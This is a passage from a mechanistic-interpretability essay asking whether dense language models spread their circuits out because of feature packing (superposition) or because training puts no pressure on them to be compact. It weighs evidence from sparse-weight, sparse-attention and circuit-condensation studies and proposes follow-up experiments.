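Researchers could study how a dense model closes lists by starting with prompts for which the candidate algorithms give different answers, such as a flat list after two finished ones. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows why such prompts are useful: its circuits for the two-name task agreed until the two names had the same gender. If the dense model made the mistake that comes from averaging only opening brackets, that would be much better evidence that it uses this algorithm than its failure on long lists.

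The next step would be to look for where the dense model represents the share of opening brackets, then swap that value between prompts. If the model uses this share, giving a short nested list the value from a long nested list should make it predict `]`, whereas a model that stores only whether the list is nested would still predict `]]`.

The size of the effect would help distinguish the three possibilities. If the dense model runs a spread-out copy of the compact algorithm, the swap should change its answer about as much as it does in the sparse model. If it has several partial mechanisms, the change should be smaller, because the other mechanisms would still favour `]]`. If it uses a different algorithm, the swap should have little or no effect, although the researchers might also see no effect because they swapped along the wrong direction. They would also need to check that swapping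 an unrelated quantity, found in the same way, does not change the answer.

The quote experiment with bridges is a simple version of this test, and its result is consistent with the dense model running a spread-out copy of the sparse model's algorithm. Nobody has reported a comparable swap for brackets or variable types in a dense model. The premise is therefore plausible for closing quotes, where there are few sensible alternatives to copying the quote type. It is much less certain for brackets, because models can learn many methods and the main evidence is an error that several of those methods share.

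## Why dense training spreads circuits out

According to the sixth premise of the main argument, dense models have larger circuits because they pack many features into limited width, or because of how training works. If the other premises hold and dense models' circuits are still larger after a fair count, researchers can try to tell these causes apart by forcing a model's circuits to be compact.

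### What each explanation predicts

On the packing explanation, compact circuits should make a dense model worse at predicting text, and making it wider should restore the lost ability.

On the missing-pressure explanation, which blames a training loss that never rewards compactness, compact circuits should cost almost nothing.

For example, suppose a dense model has a loss of 2.00. If compacting its circuits raises the loss to 2.30, and doubling the width brings it back to 2.00, that fits the packing explanation. If compacting them raises the loss only to 2.01, that fits the explanation that training put no pressure on the model to keep its circuits compact.

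A large increase in loss is weaker evidence than a small one. A method that makes circuits compact may also reduce how much the model can store or make training harder, and either could raise the loss even in a model with no overlapping features. A small increase is harder to explain away, provided the method makes the whole model compact.

### Four kinds of sparsity

Few methods do that, because each restricts only one part of the computation. Some limit weights or active neurons. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) limits how many earlier tokens each attention head reads from. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) limits the edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, for one behaviour at a time.

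| Study | What becomes sparse | What can stay dense | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weights, and to a lesser extent activations | The bigram table | A new model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Active MLP neurons | Weights and attention | A new model |
| Draye and colleagues | Attention between tokens | Weights and MLP blocks | A trained dense model |
| Senthil Kumar | Edges between components, for one behaviour | The inside of each component, and all other behaviours | A trained dense model |

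A model can be sparse in one of these ways but not in another. For example, an attention head may read from only one token but still copy a hundred overlapping features from it.

### What sparsity costs and what width buys back

Gao and colleagues compared pretraining loss with circuit size in models of different widths and L0. When they lowered L0 without changing the total number of weights, the circuits shrank and the predictions got worse. Widening the model at the same L0 also shrank the circuits, but it improved the predictions.

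Both results match the packing explanation, but the drop in prediction quality when L0 is lowered is only weak evidence for it. Going from 100 million nonzero weights to 1 million removes 99% of the weights the model can use to store information, so its predictions would get worse even if none of its features overlapped.

The effect of width is better evidence because the number of nonzero weights stays the same. If the width doubles, each weight matrix has four times as many positions, and the average neuron has half as many connections. The model has more room to give features their own channels.

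Some of the improvement in loss may still come from extra storage. A sparse model stores information in the positions of its nonzero weights as well as in their values. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying the positions takes about L0 × log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights, so quadrupling N adds two bits for every nonzero weight. These models were also under pressure to be sparse throughout training, so they don't show what a dense model would do with more capacity.

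Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different widths and different limits on activity. If M is the number of MLP neurons per residual channel and K is the number allowed to be active, the loss was roughly

1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015).

By this formula, lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider offsets the increase. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer also had about the same loss as a sparse one with eight times as many (8,192), as one would expect if each neuron in the dense model had several functions.

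Width alone did much less to separate those jobs. The researchers had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
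| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Making the dense model eight times wider raised the score by 0.06, and limiting activity at that width raised it by another 0.20. This favours the explanation that dense training spreads circuits out because it puts too little pressure on the model to keep them compact, rather than because the model has too few neurons. The wide dense model had as many neurons as the sparse one but still didn't use them as cleanly.

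Packing could still be the explanation if the wide dense model filled its extra neurons with extra features. Loss fell steadily with width in these experiments, so the model did use them. The residual stream also had only 256 channels in every model, which could have forced features to overlap there.

### The cost in computation

Much of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation that Gao and colleagues estimate is due to hardware, not to giving features their own neurons.

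The fastest units on a modern GPU, called Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered through a block. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted on zeros. Even if a sparse model could match a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights, it would therefore need about 1,000 times as much computation on this hardware.

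A GPU can skip the zeros by using circuits other than its Tensor Cores, but on Nvidia's H100 those circuits perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Training also has to compute updates for the zero weights. Gao and colleagues expect some penalty on any hardware, because a chip needs extra space for wiring that can send any weight anywhere.

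Sparse models are also harder to optimise. The search for connections is inefficient, and many neurons die, meaning that they stop responding to any input. Better training could reduce these problems without changing how much capacity compact circuits need.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) show how much engineering can matter in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their models force the input to each MLP through a large set of fixed feature directions, only a few of which can be active at once. They estimate that training such a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a similarly capable dense model.

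A standard version of this bottleneck, which stores its directions in memory, made training 3.15 times slower per token than training a dense model. The redesigned version computes the directions as needed and was only 1.22 times slower. It still required 6.7 times as many training tokens to match the dense model's loss, which slow hardware can't explain. The extra tokens could be due to harder optimisation, too little room for features, or both.

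These models have sparse activations, so their computational requirements don't carry over directly to models with sparse weights. For weight-sparse models, the number of nonzero weights at equal loss would better measure the penalty for compactness than the amount of computation.

### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

Korznikov and colleagues also tested packing directly. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons and no limit on activity to reproduce the outputs of one MLP layer from their sparse model, which had 8,192 neurons. The dense layer copied the original well but not perfectly, with a normalised error of 0.078.

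The researchers then measured which dense neurons were active when each original neuron was. Roughly 20 dense neurons accounted for about 80% of the activity associated with an original neuron. Conversely, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. These numbers are consistent, because if each of the 8,192 original neurons is spread over 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron represents 160 original neurons on average.

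One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". Its weights reflected the mixture too. Across the layer, a dense neuron's weights had an average similarity of about 0.60 to a weighted average of the original neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration that packing can spread out a circuit. A circuit that used one of the original neurons would have to use about 20 in the dense layer, each of which would also serve many other features. This was unavoidable because the dense layer had only an eighth as many neurons. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary dense models are that short of neurons.

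A dense copy with all 8,192 neurons would be a useful control. If it also mixed unrelated features, a shortage of neurons could not explain the mixing.

### How much a layer can compute in superposition

When a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls this an application of the pigeonhole principle. It is less obvious that a layer can compute new features while they overlap.

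Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a layer that has to detect which pairs of features are active together. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. Their construction uses far fewer by assigning each neuron a random group of features and making it respond when at least two are active.

Suppose four neurons watch the groups {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, B, F}. Each outputs the number of active features in its group minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. To detect A and B together, a later layer averages the four outputs:

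- If A and B are active, all four neurons output 1, and the average is 1.
- If A and C are active, only the neuron watching {A, B, C} outputs 1, and the average is 0.25.

The 0.25 is interference, and averaging more neurons would shrink it. The method doesn't reduce the number of neurons for six features, but with many features the same neurons serve a huge number of pairs. The number of neurons needed for m features grows roughly as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the input features also overlap. Hänni and colleagues extended the method to deep networks, where layers of width d can reproduce a sparse circuit whose layers are about d^1.5 wide.

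Each pair now involves four neurons instead of one. The layer needs fewer neurons in total because each circuit uses more of them. According to the packing explanation, the same tradeoff occurs in dense models.

They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains these pairs. A later layer can read any pair by adding up all the neurons with suitable plus and minus signs. This gives some support to the missing-pressure explanation. An untrained model starts with the information spread over every neuron, and if the model only has to learn to read it, nothing makes it gather the information into one place.

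In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to show a limit on how tightly features can be packed. Suppose a layer must be able to put 1,000 features into any order, depending on its weights. There are 1,000! possible orders, and telling them apart takes about 8,530 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, a square weight matrix needs at least 33 neurons on each side, however the features are arranged.

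For a broad class of such problems, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, or about 380,000 for 2,048 neurons if we ignore an unknown constant factor. They can store many more, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

This limit comes from the number of weights, so the choice between explanations depends on how close a dense layer is to it. If the layer computes close to the maximum number of features, it needs nearly all of its weights, and no model of the same width could compute the same features with 1 weight in 1,000. If it computes far fewer, it may have plenty of room for compact circuits.

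Nobody knows how close real models are to the limit. Adler and Shavit note that researchers found roughly twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. But the theory covers simple logical operations in which few features are active at once, and a language model may not use its weights as efficiently as the limit allows. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy model trained to detect pairs had dense circuits without approaching the limit, because it was short of neurons but had plenty of weights.

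### Removing attention between tokens

Draye and colleagues tested whether trained dense models could still work with much less attention. They put a gate between every pair of tokens in each head. The gate that lets token i read from token j opens with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are the query and key and σ converts any number to a probability. A closed gate blocks all information from j to i in that head.

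Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the target and eases when the loss goes over it.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention edges still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A loss increase of 0.02 raises perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 raises it by about 4%. Neither model became wider, so this result is what we would expect if dense training spreads circuits out because nothing pushes it to keep them compact.

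The circuits shrank too. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, down from 61. Across several tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

The reduction in edges follows partly from the method, because a model that uses 0.22% of its attention edges can't have many in a circuit. The reduction in heads is better evidence, but retraining could have moved some of the computation into MLP blocks, which these counts leave out.

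Some of the edges probably carried little information to begin with. Without an attention sink, a head always has to attend to something, and many of GPT-2's heads put much of their weight on the first token. Gates allow a head to attend to nothing, and from layer 5 onward the sparse model put almost no weight on the first token.

Besides deleting unused edges, the retraining partly rearranged the model's circuits. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40 to 50%. Individual attention edges overlapped by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. The original training could have found the new arrangement, but its objective did not reward it.

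### Retraining one behaviour at a time

Senthil Kumar put pressure on a single behaviour. The method starts with all the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks in a dense model and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated importance to the behaviour.
2. Cut the lowest 30%, replacing their signals with those from a prompt that has a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's predictions.
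4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour is within 5 percentage points of its starting level and perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight dense models, from GPT-2 to models with 4 billion parameters. The final circuits had 8.1 times fewer edges on average than those found by a standard search of the original models, and they were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

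Most of the reduction in circuit size came from the retraining. Without weight changes, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Training the adapter without any cuts left edge importance as widely spread as before. These results fit the missing-pressure explanation, since training concentrated the behaviour only when something rewarded concentration.

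The size of the reduction depended heavily on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Average reduction in edges |
|---|---|
| Completing the description of a Python function (a docstring) | 2.7-fold |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 5.1-fold |
| Choosing the right name in a sentence with two people | 17.7-fold |
| Copying from a repeated sequence (induction) | 18.2-fold |

For names and copying, the cuts stopped when accuracy on the behaviour began to fall. Where the limit on general perplexity stopped the cuts first, the reduction was smaller. Making those circuits more compact would have damaged the model's other abilities. This would be expected from packing, but retraining on one narrow task might cause such damage anyway.

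Making the circuit compact also made the model slightly worse at predicting general text. Perplexity on a separate set of Wikipedia articles rose by a median of 9%, or about 0.09 nats per token. That is a larger increase than in the attention experiment, for only one compact circuit.

The other behaviours remained as spread out as before. A model may have room to make any one circuit compact but not thousands at once. The experiment therefore shows that dense models have some spare room, but it can't rule out that packing prevents them from making all their circuits compact.

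The method also counts only the edges between components, not the adapter's weights, so a head or MLP block could become more complicated inside while its connections became simpler. These circuits are easier to obtain than Gao and colleagues' because the deleted edges carry signals from a matched prompt instead of averages.

### Redundancy

A circuit can also be large because several parts do the same job. This is different from packing, in which one part does several jobs. Earlier examples include the six neurons in Llama that all make a word starting with a vowel more likely, and the layer in the sparse bracket circuit that repeats the previous layer's count.

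Senthil Kumar's results suggest that redundancy is common in dense models. In a typical circuit from the original models, deleting any single edge had little effect on accuracy, whereas every edge was necessary in the retrained circuits with at most eight edges.

For GPT-2's name task, retraining reduced the circuit from 61 heads to 24. It removed three of the eight backup heads that earlier researchers had identified, which mainly take over when the usual heads fail, but kept all three of the main heads that copy the name. Redundancy could also help explain why a search of GPT-2 can find many working circuits with little overlap.

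Redundant copies may persist simply because the loss doesn't penalise them. Training may also reward copies directly. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off activations during training, so a model does better if it has a backup.

Copies can also help when features are packed together, because averaging over them reduces interference. Suppose a feature adds 1 to each neuron that reads it, and other features add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, a single neuron is wrong about 16% of the time. If 16 neurons have independent noise, their average has a standard deviation of 0.125 and is wrong about 0.003% of the time. The construction by Hänni and colleagues relies on the same kind of averaging.

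Researchers can tell these causes apart by removing the copies and looking at the model's errors. If the copies served no purpose, the model should do as well as before once the remaining signal is adjusted to the right strength. If they were averaging out noise, errors should appear when many unrelated features are active together, and a wider model should need fewer copies.

Oskin's penalty on units that are active together also discourages copies. Without the penalty, the model built its concepts from shared parts that fed into many later units, while with it, each concept had its own unit that took a wide range of inputs. The penalty didn't reduce quality on ordinary text, so the shared parts weren't necessary for that quality.

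### Matching the explanations to the kinds of spreading

The best explanation for why attention spreads across tokens is that dense training doesn't push models to use fewer edges. More than 99% of the attention edges in two dense models could be removed without widening the models and with only a small loss of ability. The same lack of pressure explains much of the spread across heads and MLP blocks for behaviours such as copying, where retraining removed most of the edges. Many of those edges were probably redundant.

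Packing best explains why a single neuron or residual channel can carry many unrelated features. The compressed layer shows how a shortage of neurons causes this mixing, and weight-sparse models improve when they are made wider with the same number of nonzero weights. But the wide dense model still had neurons that were hard to describe, which suggests that width isn't enough and that training also has to reward keeping features separate.

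The 16-fold gap between Gao and colleagues' dense and sparse models probably has both causes, since their circuits include attention channels, neurons and residual channels. The sixth premise allows for both, so it is plausible as stated. It isn't known how much each cause contributes, because no one has compacted a whole dense model at fixed width and measured the loss in ability.

Researchers could test this by extending Senthil Kumar's method to many behaviours in the same model, condensing 1, then 10, then 100 circuits together and measuring perplexity on other text each time. If the circuits were spread out only because training put no pressure on them to be compact, each additional circuit should raise perplexity only slightly. If the model lacked room for compact circuits, the increase per circuit should grow as more of them are condensed, and it should start growing at a higher number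 of circuits in a wider model.
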